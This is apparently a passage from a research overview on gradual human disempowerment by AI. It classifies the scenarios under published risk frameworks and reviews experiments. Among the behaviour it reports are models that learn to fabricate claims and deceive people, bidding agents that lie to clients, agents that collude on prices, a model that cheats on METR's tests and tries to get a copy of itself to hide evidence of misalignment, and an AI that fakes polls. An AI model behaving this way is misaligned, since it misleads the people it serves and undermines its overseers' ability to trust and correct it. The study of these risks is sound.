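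Researchers also disagree about whether power-seeking has to come from a system's own plans. One argued that as long as people can switch a system off, it has to deceive them to cause an existential catastrophe. A system that never considered deception would ask people to help with its harmful plans, and they would stop it. Another replied that no system needs to plan deception. Training on human approval already rewards answers that mislead people, and companies whose AI systems mislead people in ways that gain influence will tend to earn more and grow. In that case the systems in effect seek power because competition has selected them for it, and a structural remedy might work as well as a technical one.

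### Can people be stuck without an opponent?

Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of influence they describe "effectively irreversible", although no AI system has to plan it. Past societies eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. AI would remove this limit because societies would no longer rely on people. People who want to reverse course would also have less power to do so each year, as in the example where the chance of recovery keeps halving.

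*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, similarly describes a scenario in which control erodes as people grow more dependent on AI, ending in "irreversible entanglement" without any AI seizing power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises three routes to disempowerment that Adam Bales distinguished in 2024. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get what they want. In disenfranchisement, they play the key role in deciding humanity's future. The last two could result from AI systems that don't rule over people but are merely better than them at most things.

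Christiano gave two reasons on AXRP why people would struggle to take back work they had delegated to AI. One is that people may have no other way to do the work nearly as well, so giving up AI would be a very hard coordination problem even if the AI systems didn't resist. The other is that the systems could stop them if there were, say, 10 billion humans and 100 billion AI systems about as capable as humans. Even then, he did not expect a war by default. He imagined someone who is very rich on paper but whose instructions never have any effect, and who never finds out whom to hold accountable.

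Suppose the city's residents regain control of the council after twenty years, and it orders the firms to bring back human patrols. If the systems are obedient, they will comply, train the recruits in the skills that people have lost, and cover the shifts until the recruits are ready. The change might take five or ten years, but dependency alone would only delay it. Dependency, one of the two mechanisms that Clarke and Shah considered most important, therefore looks much weaker if the systems are obedient.

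But the council first has to give the order, and it may not if it fears that businesses will move to a neighbouring city with cheaper automated patrols, or if the firms' owners control it. An agreement between cities could remove that fear. Owners who want to keep control are a more lasting obstacle, because obedient systems would help them keep it. Dictatorships have often ended when the ruler died, the leaders quarrelled or the army changed sides. Rulers with AI soldiers and officials would need fewer allies, and could arrange in advance for their successors to hold power. People could be stuck in such a state for a very long time without any misaligned AI, but their opponents would be human. It is hardest to show that recovery might never come even if nobody, human or machine, wanted to prevent it.

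### Are half-controlled worlds stable?

In the comments on Christiano's 2019 essay, Carl Shulman claims that people with fairly well-aligned AI would soon regain full control, while those without it would lose nearly everything. If he is right, the yearly chance of recovery would quickly approach either certainty or zero, rather than slowly decline, depending on whether people still had AI systems they could trust. Lost skills and lobbying would then matter mainly if they delayed a repair until it was too late.

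The commenter SoerenMind also expected an extreme in the end, but thought the hopeful one would be difficult to reach. Somewhat aligned systems asked to solve alignment may aim at the wrong thing, as they do with other tasks. People would therefore need solutions they could check, and if they could check them, supervising AI would have been relatively easy anyway. Still, SoerenMind thought it plausible that people could start with one system that is somewhat aligned and somewhat smarter than they are, and use each generation to align the next.

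Shulman's argument also assumes that whoever has the better AI wants to undo the damage. His example was reversing the manipulation caused by Facebook maximising clicks. Users would want that, but a company that earns money from clicks might not, and its aligned AI would serve the company. Better alignment makes a half-controlled world unstable only if the people who control the AI dislike that world.

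Shulman allowed for only one stable mixture, in which AI systems control some countries but not others. People in the remaining countries would keep control at home but have only a limited say in what happens elsewhere. Humanity would permanently lose part of its influence, an outcome between Shulman's two extremes.

### How bad would it be?

A permanent loss of influence need not be terrible for the people who live with it. Clarke listed four possibilities:

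| Compared with today | What happens |
|---|---|
| Much worse | People become vastly less powerful than AI systems and slowly die out, as many insect species do now. |
| Worse | Disease and ageing are gone, but people have no real freedom or understanding of the world and spend their lives in addictive, unrewarding virtual realities. |
| Better | Human values are one influence among many, and humanity can use only 1 per cent of the resources in space that it might have reached. |
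| Much better | People correct the proxies along the way until these capture much of what they value. They lead fairly worthwhile lives, though humanity still falls short of its full potential. |

Clarke thought Christiano had something like the third in mind, but could not see why it should be the most likely. He suggested comparing proxies that people already use. The pressure on academics to publish does some harm, but much important research still gets done. CompStat's targets, by contrast, may have left American cities less safe than they would otherwise have been.

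Whether the milder outcomes count as catastrophes depends on the standard. Christiano said on AXRP that he judges outcomes by how much of humanity's potential is lost, with no sharp line between a drastic loss and a moderate one. By that measure, a future limited to 1 per cent of the available resources could be a loss of up to 99 per cent, even if everyone alive were better off than people are now. Kulveit and colleagues also consider losing control over economic resources an enormous loss of potential, even if living standards never fall below today's. Many people would disagree, and some would gladly choose that future over the present.

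The milder outcomes may also be harder to escape. People can see that something has gone wrong after a famine or a massacre, but people who are healthy and growing richer have little reason to risk a fight over who directs the economy. Clarke similarly argued that governments would probably have acted sooner on climate change if its effects had appeared faster, but that if AI changes society too quickly, the first clear warning may come too late. He was very unsure how these effects would balance, but leaned towards thinking faster change is worse, because institutions move slowly even when they are alarmed.

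## Where do current risk frameworks place these scenarios?

Published lists of AI risks differ in whether they include a permanent loss of human influence and, if they do, where they place it.

Bengio and colleagues divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Under malfunctions they discuss "active" loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. In "passive" loss of control, people rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions that their own control weakens. They note in a footnote that the chapter on human autonomy, under systemic risks, partly covers similar scenarios.

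Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from very capable AI. The first author is the Rohin Shah who commented on Christiano's and Clarke's essays, and Allan Dafoe, who helped introduce the idea of structural risk, is a co-author. They group risks by the kind of measure that would reduce them:

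- **Misuse:** a user deliberately has the AI system do harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without knowing that it will.
- **Structural risks:** harm comes from the interaction of many people, organisations or systems, with no single one at fault.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a project based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collects existing classifications of AI risk. Its March 2026 text covers 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. Version 4 of the database added nine of those frameworks and about 200 categories of risk (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025). The repository classifies risks by cause and, separately, by the area of life they affect.

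Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they are following the AI Act. Under the code, companies with the most capable models must always assess four risks, and loss of control is the closest of the four to these scenarios. The code defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

Three older classifications are also useful comparisons. In 2022, members of DeepMind's safety team reviewed published stories of AI catastrophe and sorted them by the technical fault in the systems and by how that fault led to disaster. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published an overview with four categories, which *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* lists as malicious use, AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. The same year, Andrew Critch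 and Stuart Russell proposed a taxonomy based on accountability, which considers whose actions led to a harm, whether those people acted together, and whether they acted deliberately.

In the table below, "stated" means the framework discusses the scenario or cites the work behind it, and "inferred" means the placement follows from the framework's definitions.

| Framework | What it sorts by | Part I | Part II | Gradual disempowerment |
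|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report 2026, Bengio and colleagues | Malice, malfunction or wider social change | Malfunction for the faulty objectives, systemic for the slow loss of control (inferred) | Malfunction, as active loss of control (inferred) | Systemic, as passive loss of control (inferred) |
| Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, Shah and colleagues | Which measures would reduce the risk | Misalignment and structural (inferred) | Misalignment (inferred) | Structural (stated) |
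| MIT AI Risk Repository, Slattery and colleagues | Cause and, separately, area affected | Caused by AI or by humans, affecting human agency and autonomy (inferred) | Caused by AI, intentional, with AI pursuing its own goals (inferred) | Cause "other", affecting human agency and autonomy (inferred) |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Large-scale harm from the most capable models | Mostly outside the four required risks until people can no longer direct the systems (inferred) | Loss of control (inferred) | Not among the four (inferred) |
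| DeepMind's 2022 review | Technical fault and route to catastrophe | Faulty objectives, with harm through many interacting systems (stated) | Misaligned power-seeking (stated) | No clear place, because the review covers only misalignment (inferred) |
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | Source of the danger | Rogue AIs for the proxies, AI race for the competition (inferred) | Rogue AIs (inferred) | AI race (inferred) |
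| Critch and Russell, 2023 | Who is accountable | Diffusion of responsibility (inferred) | Diffusion of responsibility (inferred) | Diffusion of responsibility (inferred) |

Most of these placements are inferences, and another reader could reasonably place some of the scenarios differently. Part II is the easiest to place, because nearly every framework has a category for AI systems that work against people. Part I is the hardest, and three of the frameworks split it between two categories.

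### Why the placements differ

The 2022 review covered only stories about misaligned AI, so it could sort them by what was wrong with the systems. This helps researchers choose which technical problem to work on. But a scenario in which every system does what its user wants has no technical fault to sort by, and most of what Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen in that scenario.

Critch and Russell take nearly the opposite approach, classifying risks without regard to what an AI system is trying to do. Their first type, diffusion of responsibility, covers harm from technology that many people created and for which no one is uniquely accountable. It includes both Part I and Part II, as well as a version of Critch's production web. The other types are harms that turn out bigger than expected, harms that turn out worse than expected, willful indifference, criminal weaponization and weaponization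 by states. Part II would count as worse than expected if a single developer had accidentally trained its influence-seeking systems.

DeepMind's 2025 plan classifies risks partly by who has bad intent, because hostile users and hostile machines require different defences. Shah and colleagues describe an AI system that helps plan a city and decides that every neighbourhood should have the same layout. It persuades the planners to adopt this design, fabricates polls showing public support and hides complaints. They classify this as misalignment, although the false polls would leave officials as poorly informed as the false crime figures do in Part I. One system is at fault, and a better-trained one would not have behaved this way.

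Their definition of misalignment is broader than the word "knowingly" suggests. A system counts as knowing something if the reason for its harmful output lies in the system or its training, even if it could not state that reason. For instance, they count a loan program biased against minority applicants as misaligned. The simple program that sends patrols wherever people phone most would probably count too, because its developers trained it on the wrong thing. Under Christiano's definition, it was doubtful whether a program that simple could be misaligned.

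Under this definition, an inspector can judge whether a system is misaligned for any given input by examining the system alone. To find misuse, mistakes or structural risks, the inspector also has to look at how people use it. An inspector with a perfect view of a security firm's software would discover that it discourages callers, but not that the council takes districts away from firms that report honest figures.

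In DeepMind's scheme, Shah and colleagues also describe structural risks as developing slowly enough that, in principle, there is plenty of time to counteract them. This description fits a decline lasting decades, but it fits Part I less well if Christiano was right that a takeover might follow within about a year. Kulveit and colleagues would object that having more time helps little if people are losing the power to act.

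The two official documents differ most in how they define "systemic". Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines systemic risks as those that arise from the way AI changes behaviour, organisations or society, "rather than directly from AI capabilities". The EU's definition ties them to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A country that gradually handed its hiring, policing and insurance decisions to thousands of simple programs would face a systemic risk under the first definition but not the second, because no advanced model would be involved.

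### One scenario, several classes

The criterion's effect is easiest to see when the facts stay the same. Suppose the city's security firms have systems that discourage complaints, although none of the owners asked for this. No advanced model is involved, and nobody outside the city suffers.

- Judged by the fault in the system, this is outer misalignment, because the training objective left out what residents care about.
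- Judged by human intent, it is an accident. No owner meant to suppress complaints, so it isn't misuse.
- Judged by scale and capability, it is not a systemic risk under EU law, since the harm is local and the software is ordinary.
- Judged by who could prevent it, it is structural, because only the council can change the contract.

All four answers are correct, and none of them contradicts another.

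In Slattery and colleagues' causal classification, whether an outcome is intentional can depend on what is named as its cause. The classification records whether a human or an AI system caused a risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. An outcome counts as intentional if it was the expected result of pursuing a goal. The suppression is therefore intentional if the dispatch system is the cause, because the system was pursuing fewer complaints, but unintentional if the firm's developers are the cause, because they wanted safer streets.

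Someone coding this scenario could also choose "other" as the cause, which covers unclear cases and harm that arises from interactions between people and AI systems. About 21 per cent of the coded risks have this label. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks come from such interactions, and they found existing classifications rarely explain how. Only 7 per cent of the frameworks they reviewed covered risks from multiple AI agents.

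Harms are particularly hard to classify by cause when no agent is obviously responsible. Slattery and colleagues could not code every risk they collected, and they cite "damage to political and economic institutions" as a description too broad to code. Someone summarizing gradual disempowerment in one line might use similar words, so a database built from short descriptions may record slow scenarios less fully than sudden ones.

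### What a laboratory leaves out of its plan

DeepMind's plan is the clearest example of how classifying a risk affects what an organisation proposes to do about it. Shah and colleagues give an example of structural risk in which AI systems may take over more and more political and economic responsibilities while humanity gradually loses control, citing Kulveit and colleagues' paper and Critch's 2021 essay. They exclude all structural risks from the plan's scope.

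The section lengths reflect that decision. The misalignment chapter runs nearly forty pages and the misuse chapter about fourteen, while the section on structural risks is about one page. The plan addresses misalignment through better human oversight of AI work, training on a wider range of situations, monitoring, and limits on what a system can access, but it only lists examples of structural risks.

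Shah and colleagues argue that structural risks often need tailored responses, and that a single technical solution is unlikely to work for most of them. They add that an AI developer is poorly placed to provide new norms and institutions, and that deciding what counts as a solution may take a wider political debate. These are good reasons for a technical team to concentrate on technical problems, and few people would want a company to redesign their government in response to a structural risk.

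They also argue that technical work will help indirectly. If developers can align models to any target they choose, governments can require models to meet standards that are hard to specify precisely. In the city, the council could demand software that treats callers fairly, and the firms could build it. This supports the view that technical and structural remedies work together, although the council would still have to choose to make such a rule.

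The plan is a technical research agenda, and Shah and colleagues call governance "equally if not more important", so the omission doesn't show that DeepMind as a whole ignores the subject. The label only partly explains the omission, because gradual disempowerment would be hard for a laboratory to fix under any name. But the label determines where the scenario goes. If Shah and colleagues had decided that an economy of proxy-optimizing systems was mainly a case of faulty objectives, it would have fallen within the plan's longest chapter.

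The plan also leaves out mistakes, because good methods for handling them already exist. Shah and colleagues think that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and releasing systems in stages, makes severe harm from mistakes much less likely. The plan leaves out structural risks largely because the methods for handling them would have to come from elsewhere.

### Loss of control without loss of influence

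The EU's code has a similar gap, because its four required risks do not include a gradual loss of human influence. It defines loss of control in terms of a particular model, and in the early years of Part I people can still direct or shut down each model. The owner of a security firm could switch off her dispatch system at any time, but she keeps it on because she would risk losing her contract.

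Bengio and colleagues' definition of active loss of control requires systems to operate outside *anyone's* control, so it also excludes the case of a dishonest owner whose software suppresses complaints as intended. The owner still controls the software, no matter how little influence the residents have left.

The code also tells companies to look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and a conscientious company could count gradual disempowerment as a risk to society as a whole. But a company that has to identify a risk for itself can more easily decide that the risk doesn't apply to its model. It could fairly point out that no single model causes the disempowerment.

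Reporting requirements have the same problem. Bengio and colleagues note that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others have signed the code, which commits them to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the EU's AI Office. A model taking over a data centre would clearly be a serious incident, but no one has an incident to report when a ministry replaces its last clerks or when wage taxes fall from 21 to 20 per cent of a government's revenue.

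Google signed the code and owns DeepMind, but it has no specific task related to gradual disempowerment under either the code's four required risks or DeepMind's technical plan, although DeepMind's researchers cite the paper.

A framework can have a heading that fits these scenarios but mostly cover other risks under it. Bengio and colleagues' chapter on human autonomy is mostly about whether individuals who use AI lose skills, trust wrong answers or become emotionally dependent on chatbots, which researchers can study now. The chapter mentions that such effects might accumulate across economic, political and social systems, but it lists this as a gap in the evidence and calls the possibility highly speculative. Kulveit and colleagues' argument starts with those systems. They argue that people could keep all their skills and still lose influence because employers and governments no longer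 needed them.

### Can a scenario have two labels?

Shah and colleagues say that their four risk areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive, and that many real cases will be mixtures. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it steal a copy of itself, which would be both misalignment and misuse. They recommend starting with the measures for each area involved, but note that some combinations may need their own measures.

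Slattery and colleagues classify each risk both by cause and by area affected, which makes it possible to record that a misaligned system and a competitive market led to the same loss of human agency. But the causal scheme has only one entry for who caused a risk, so a case with several causes has to go under one of them or under "other".

Bengio and colleagues cover different risks in separate chapters, but some of the causes overlap. In their chapter on loss of control, they say that economic incentives and strategic pressure influence where organisations deploy AI, and that organisations may cut back on safeguards that are costly or slow to develop. They also note that a person could deliberately instruct a system to undermine human control. So loss of control, their main "malfunction" scenario, can involve both competition and malice.

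Critch and Russell designed their taxonomy as a decision tree in which each answer leads to a single type. This forces the user to decide who is accountable, which helps in assigning responsibility but hides any second cause.

Another solution is to classify how a scenario begins separately from how it ends. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats misalignment, harmful use, organisational failure and competitive deployment as ways a catastrophe can start, and permanent disempowerment as one way it can end. Misalignment and disempowerment are then no longer rival labels, because one is a cause and the other a result. An earlier classification, summarised in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, similarly made "collective disempowerment" a separate category of harm. Neither approach settles how much of the disempowerment is due to the systems and how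 much to competition between their owners.

Classifying a scenario under a second type of risk is useful only if someone acts on the classification. Under DeepMind's plan, Part I would probably count as both misalignment and structural risk, and so would call for the measures for both. The plan has dozens of pages of measures for misalignment but none of its own for structural risks.

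## What evidence is there so far?

Nobody has yet observed a proxy-optimizing AI economy, so researchers study single steps towards one. They have tested whether AI systems mislead people to win approval and whether AI agents deceive one another in markets, and they have measured how much people hand personal decisions to chatbots. Economists have also started to study whether employers need fewer workers. Most of the experiments use simulated people, and the field data covers only a few years.

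### Competing for customers, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, named after Alexander's essay, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, each with about 8 billion parameters, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics based on Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. Another language model played all 20, using a different personal background for each. Training then reinforced the winning version. In a variant, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of both versions. El and Zou instructed the models to be truthful.

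The trained models won more often than the untrained ones, though sometimes only barely. The biggest improvement was in Qwen's social media posts, which won 57.5 per cent of comparisons with the untrained model's posts. A larger model then checked the texts for misrepresentation, disinformation, populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. El and Zou counted an increase in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent, or from about 17 to 49 of 1,024 posts. The exception was the share of Llama's posts containing disinformation, which fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent.

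Some of the headline figures sound more dramatic than the underlying results. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. The share of Llama's pitches that were deceptive rose from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent, or about three more in a thousand. The two figures also come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3 per cent gain increased misrepresentation by only 5.7 per cent, less than the variation between repeated checks of the same texts.

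El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of personal histories. Populism and misrepresentation rose again, by 19 and 18 per cent on average. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. They also showed pairs of sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 cases. The training therefore made the pitches more persuasive to humans, but the test didn't show whether the false claims were the reason.

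The experiment supports the idea of a measurement gap, because the models learned to please an audience that couldn't check their claims. It is weaker evidence about competition, because both versions of each text came from the same model, no seller could go out of business, and no customer could return a product that didn't match its description. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might recognize fabrications and punish them.

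### The same effect without a rival

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication. The closest experiment is in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), though the persuading model had no rival. The experiment used records of trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A small language model played the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade a larger model, the juror, to convict. The prosecutor's reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror's estimated probability of conviction moved. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so an auditing model could count claims that had no basis in it.

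For a model with 4 billion parameters, training raised the average shift from 49 to 86 percentage points when the juror began at 10 per cent. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. In a trial about a man shot in Hammersmith in 1804 during a panic about a ghost, one fabricated claim was that nobody had reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing. The trained models also fabricated more when they played house sellers and nutritionists, roles they had not been trained for.

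The prosecutor used false information in 73 per cent of trials after training against a neutral juror, and in nearly all trials after training against a more sceptical one. Honest methods, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief. The reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest persuasion, so training could strengthen whichever was easier to find.

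Christiano's case for calling such behaviour misalignment assumes that a system can predict its operator's objections. Wei and colleagues found mixed evidence on this. The models got worse at recognising fabricated claims during training, especially when playing the prosecutor, so some of the falsehoods were probably mistakes. But some models given a list of forbidden tactics mentioned the prohibition in their written reasoning and then used the tactics anyway.

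Penalising dishonest tactics during training reduced them by more than half, but the smaller model's persuasiveness rose by only about 27 per cent, compared with about 75 per cent in the earlier training, which had no penalty and a simpler prompt. The models learned to recognise fabrications almost perfectly, but this hardly reduced their use of misaligned tactics. The same model served as juror and auditor, so its errors could have affected both the reward and the count of dishonest tactics.

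Such effects don't always appear. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found no statistically clear change in deception after 50 steps of a similar kind of training, half as many as in the main Old Bailey runs. The training also adjusted only a small set of added parameters. Another method, training on examples chosen for honesty, made a model lie less often.

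### When a system games its test

Companies and governments often choose AI systems by their test scores, which are also proxies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon". This is the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

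METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits a flaw in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
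|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate, so the interval in the second row is very wide. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other test results and the long-term trend that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors.

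A buyer who saw only the number of completed tasks would have greatly overestimated how much work the model could do as intended. A leading commercial model therefore had a measurement gap, whereas El and Zou had to create one in small models. But we can't tell from the evaluation what the model was trying to do. It may have learned in training to pursue high scores by any means, or it may have misunderstood what the tasks allowed. METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat. We also can't tell whether market pressure played a part, because no other system was competing with the model during the test.

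METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was easy to see and that OpenAI had shared reports of other misbehaviour. The reported incidents included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR would be more worried if future models seemed much better behaved, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Christiano had a similar worry about punishing small frauds. METR tested the model under a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI review the post, but METR says it didn't change any of its conclusions as a result.

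### Agents that bid and trade

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had AI agents compete directly for contracts, rather than address an audience as in the persuasion experiments. Each of 50 invented scenarios described what a client needed and gave two bidders private information about their real abilities, costs and schedules. The client, played by a language model, saw only what the bidders told it. An auditing model saw everything and counted the false claims. The bidders were six leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

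The models deceived the client even when their instructions didn't mention deception. In single-round bidding, each model made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 per cent of sessions. In another version, the agents could review a session, write down what they had learned and revise their own instructions. A Qwen model that had permission to deceive raised its win rate from 12 to 56 per cent this way, and its bids also contained more false claims.

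Ying and colleagues concluded that deception is an "evolutionarily stable" strategy, meaning one that rivals can't displace by behaving differently. Their experiment is too short to establish this, because each agent revised its instructions only once. The deception rate also started so high that it had little room to rise. More lying didn't always win more business. In several rounds of bidding between two of the models, the win rate was 80 per cent when the instructions didn't mention deception but only 66 per cent when they allowed it.

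A client that can never check a bidder's claims is much like a council that sees only crime reports. Many real clients can inspect the work, withhold payment or warn others. Leaving out these options makes deception look more profitable than it might be in a market with repeat customers.

More capable models have also misbehaved in simulated businesses. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, runs Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine business. Wei and colleagues cite it as a case where Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, used misaligned tactics to get better prices from suppliers. The simulation rewards the model for making money, so whether the model also disobeyed its owner depends on what the owner would have approved.

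Price collusion is easier to reconcile with obedience. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms in a simulated market. They told the agents to seek long-run profit and didn't mention collusion, but the agents settled on prices above the competitive level. Each agent did what its owner wanted, and customers paid more. This supports the view that intent-aligned systems can harm outsiders. But the result isn't a multipolar trap, because both owners benefit.

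A market can also serve people badly without deception or collusion. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a market where AI agents shopped for customers. The agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, so a business gained 10 to 30 times as much from answering quickly as from offering better quality. If real shopping agents behaved like this, businesses would have a reason to spend money on speed instead of on what customers care about.

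In all these simulations, one research team controls every agent and can stop the experiment. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, point out that this changes when agents belong to different organisations. The organisations may share some rules or, on the open internet, have no common authority. Failures can then arise between agents that no single organisation can control. They also note gaps in the evidence on how such systems fail. Laboratory marketplaces can only partly fill these gaps.

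### What people hand over to a chatbot

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of reliance on AI, used Anthropic's Claude models to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's chatbot from one week in December 2025. Two of the researchers had also co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team considered a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

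The study mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, because a single conversation seldom shows what someone values or does next. A severe case might be a chatbot that confirms a user's delusion about a government plot, or a user who leaves decisions across many areas of life to the chatbot. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three types, at 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include about 76,000 such cases.

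Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software. The study found signs that people had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and had acted against their values in 0.018 per cent. Some users, for example, sent partners or relatives messages the chatbot had written, then regretted it and told the chatbot "it wasn't me". These rates are probably underestimates, because many people who regret a decision never return to tell the chatbot.

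Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment increased over the period. They could not determine why, but the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was below average when users had acted against their values, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they hadn't noticed. Approval is therefore a flawed proxy for how well a conversation serves the user, and training directly on such ratings could make the problem worse. In a separate test, however, a standard Anthropic model for predicting people's preferences neither clearly encouraged nor discouraged disempowering answers.

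The researchers connect their findings to gradual disempowerment through competition. They expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems working alone. If those teams are more efficient but their work doesn't reflect their human members' values, a growing share of important work will stop reflecting human values. The study doesn't test this prediction, and the researchers describe the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* as more permanent, structural and pervasive than what they measured.

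People can also be empowered in the study's sense without having any influence over institutions. Even a prisoner can be empowered within a situation by understanding it and acting on their own values. A resident of the city who knows that the crime figures are false and that the council no longer needs her would count as empowered too, although she has lost all her influence. So we can't tell from the rate of disempowering conversations whether people still have leverage over institutions. The results also cover only one company's chatbot, and the study relied on that company's models to classify the conversations. The classifications were usually within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels.

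### Do employers still need people?

Employment data bears more directly on whether institutions still depend on people. In 2025, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published a study of young workers in jobs that AI can partly do, using records from the American payroll company ADP. In an August 2026 update, they found no widespread displacement, but employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

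We might expect to see this first if companies were replacing people, since it is easier to stop hiring beginners than to dismiss experienced staff. We might also see it if companies had hired too many young programmers during the pandemic and then cut back. Comparing people by age and job can rule out some of these explanations but not all.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), a Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found almost no effect. It surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots were already common at work, and users reported saving about 3 per cent of their time, but the study ruled out average effects on earnings or hours of more than about 2 per cent up to 2024. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because an average over all workers can hide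 a decline among beginners, and the Danish data comes from before AI agents were widely useful.

Companies are adopting AI gradually. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that, in a Census Bureau survey, the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. A firm counts as using AI whether it has automated a department or occasionally asks a chatbot to write an email, so this figure is weak evidence of how much firms still need their staff.

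None of these numbers shows that people have lost political leverage. Fewer jobs for young programmers would barely change the share of a government's revenue that comes from taxes on wages. That share and the damage a general strike would do to the government would both be better measures of how much it depends on its citizens than the number of firms using AI.

### Could any of these results tell the two labels apart?

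The misalignment and structural-risk explanations predict different results if someone repairs the systems' objectives but leaves the competition in place. If the objectives are the main cause of the harm, it should stop. If competition is the main cause, the harm should return as owners whose repaired systems lose business undo the repair. To test this, researchers would have to vary both the objectives and the competition, and let the owners respond.

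| Study | Did it vary what the systems were rewarded for or told to do? | Did it vary competition? | Could owners respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| El and Zou | It compared models before and after training on audience choices. | No | No |
| Wei and colleagues | Yes, with and without a penalty for dishonest tactics | No, there was never a rival. | No |
| Ying and colleagues | Yes, by encouraging honesty or deception in some runs | No, there was always a rival. | No, though the agents revised their own instructions |
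| METR | No | No | No |

The Old Bailey experiment is the closest evidence so far. Fabrications increased even without a rival, so a system can learn to mislead people because its reward is flawed. This supports the engineer's account of how the behaviour begins. But the models penalised for dishonesty were less persuasive, so a company that used one might lose customers to a company that didn't. The economist would expect the behaviour to spread this way. Wei and colleagues did not test the two kinds of model against each other.

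A better experiment could use a simulated version of the city, with real AI models running ten security firms and human players as the owners. The researchers would know the true amount of crime, while the council would see only the reports. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, a system trained on reports lowers reported crime by 30 but raises actual crime by 10, while a repaired system lowers both by 20. The researchers could then compare these conditions:

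| Systems at the start | Contracts | Can owners change the systems? | Expected change in actual crime per district |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trained on reports | Every firm keeps its district. | No | +10 |
| All repaired | The firm with the most reported crime loses its district each year. | No | −20 |
| All repaired | Every firm keeps its district. | Yes | −20, if owners have no other reason to change the systems |
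| All repaired | The firm with the most reported crime loses its district each year. | Yes | Anywhere from −20 to +10 |

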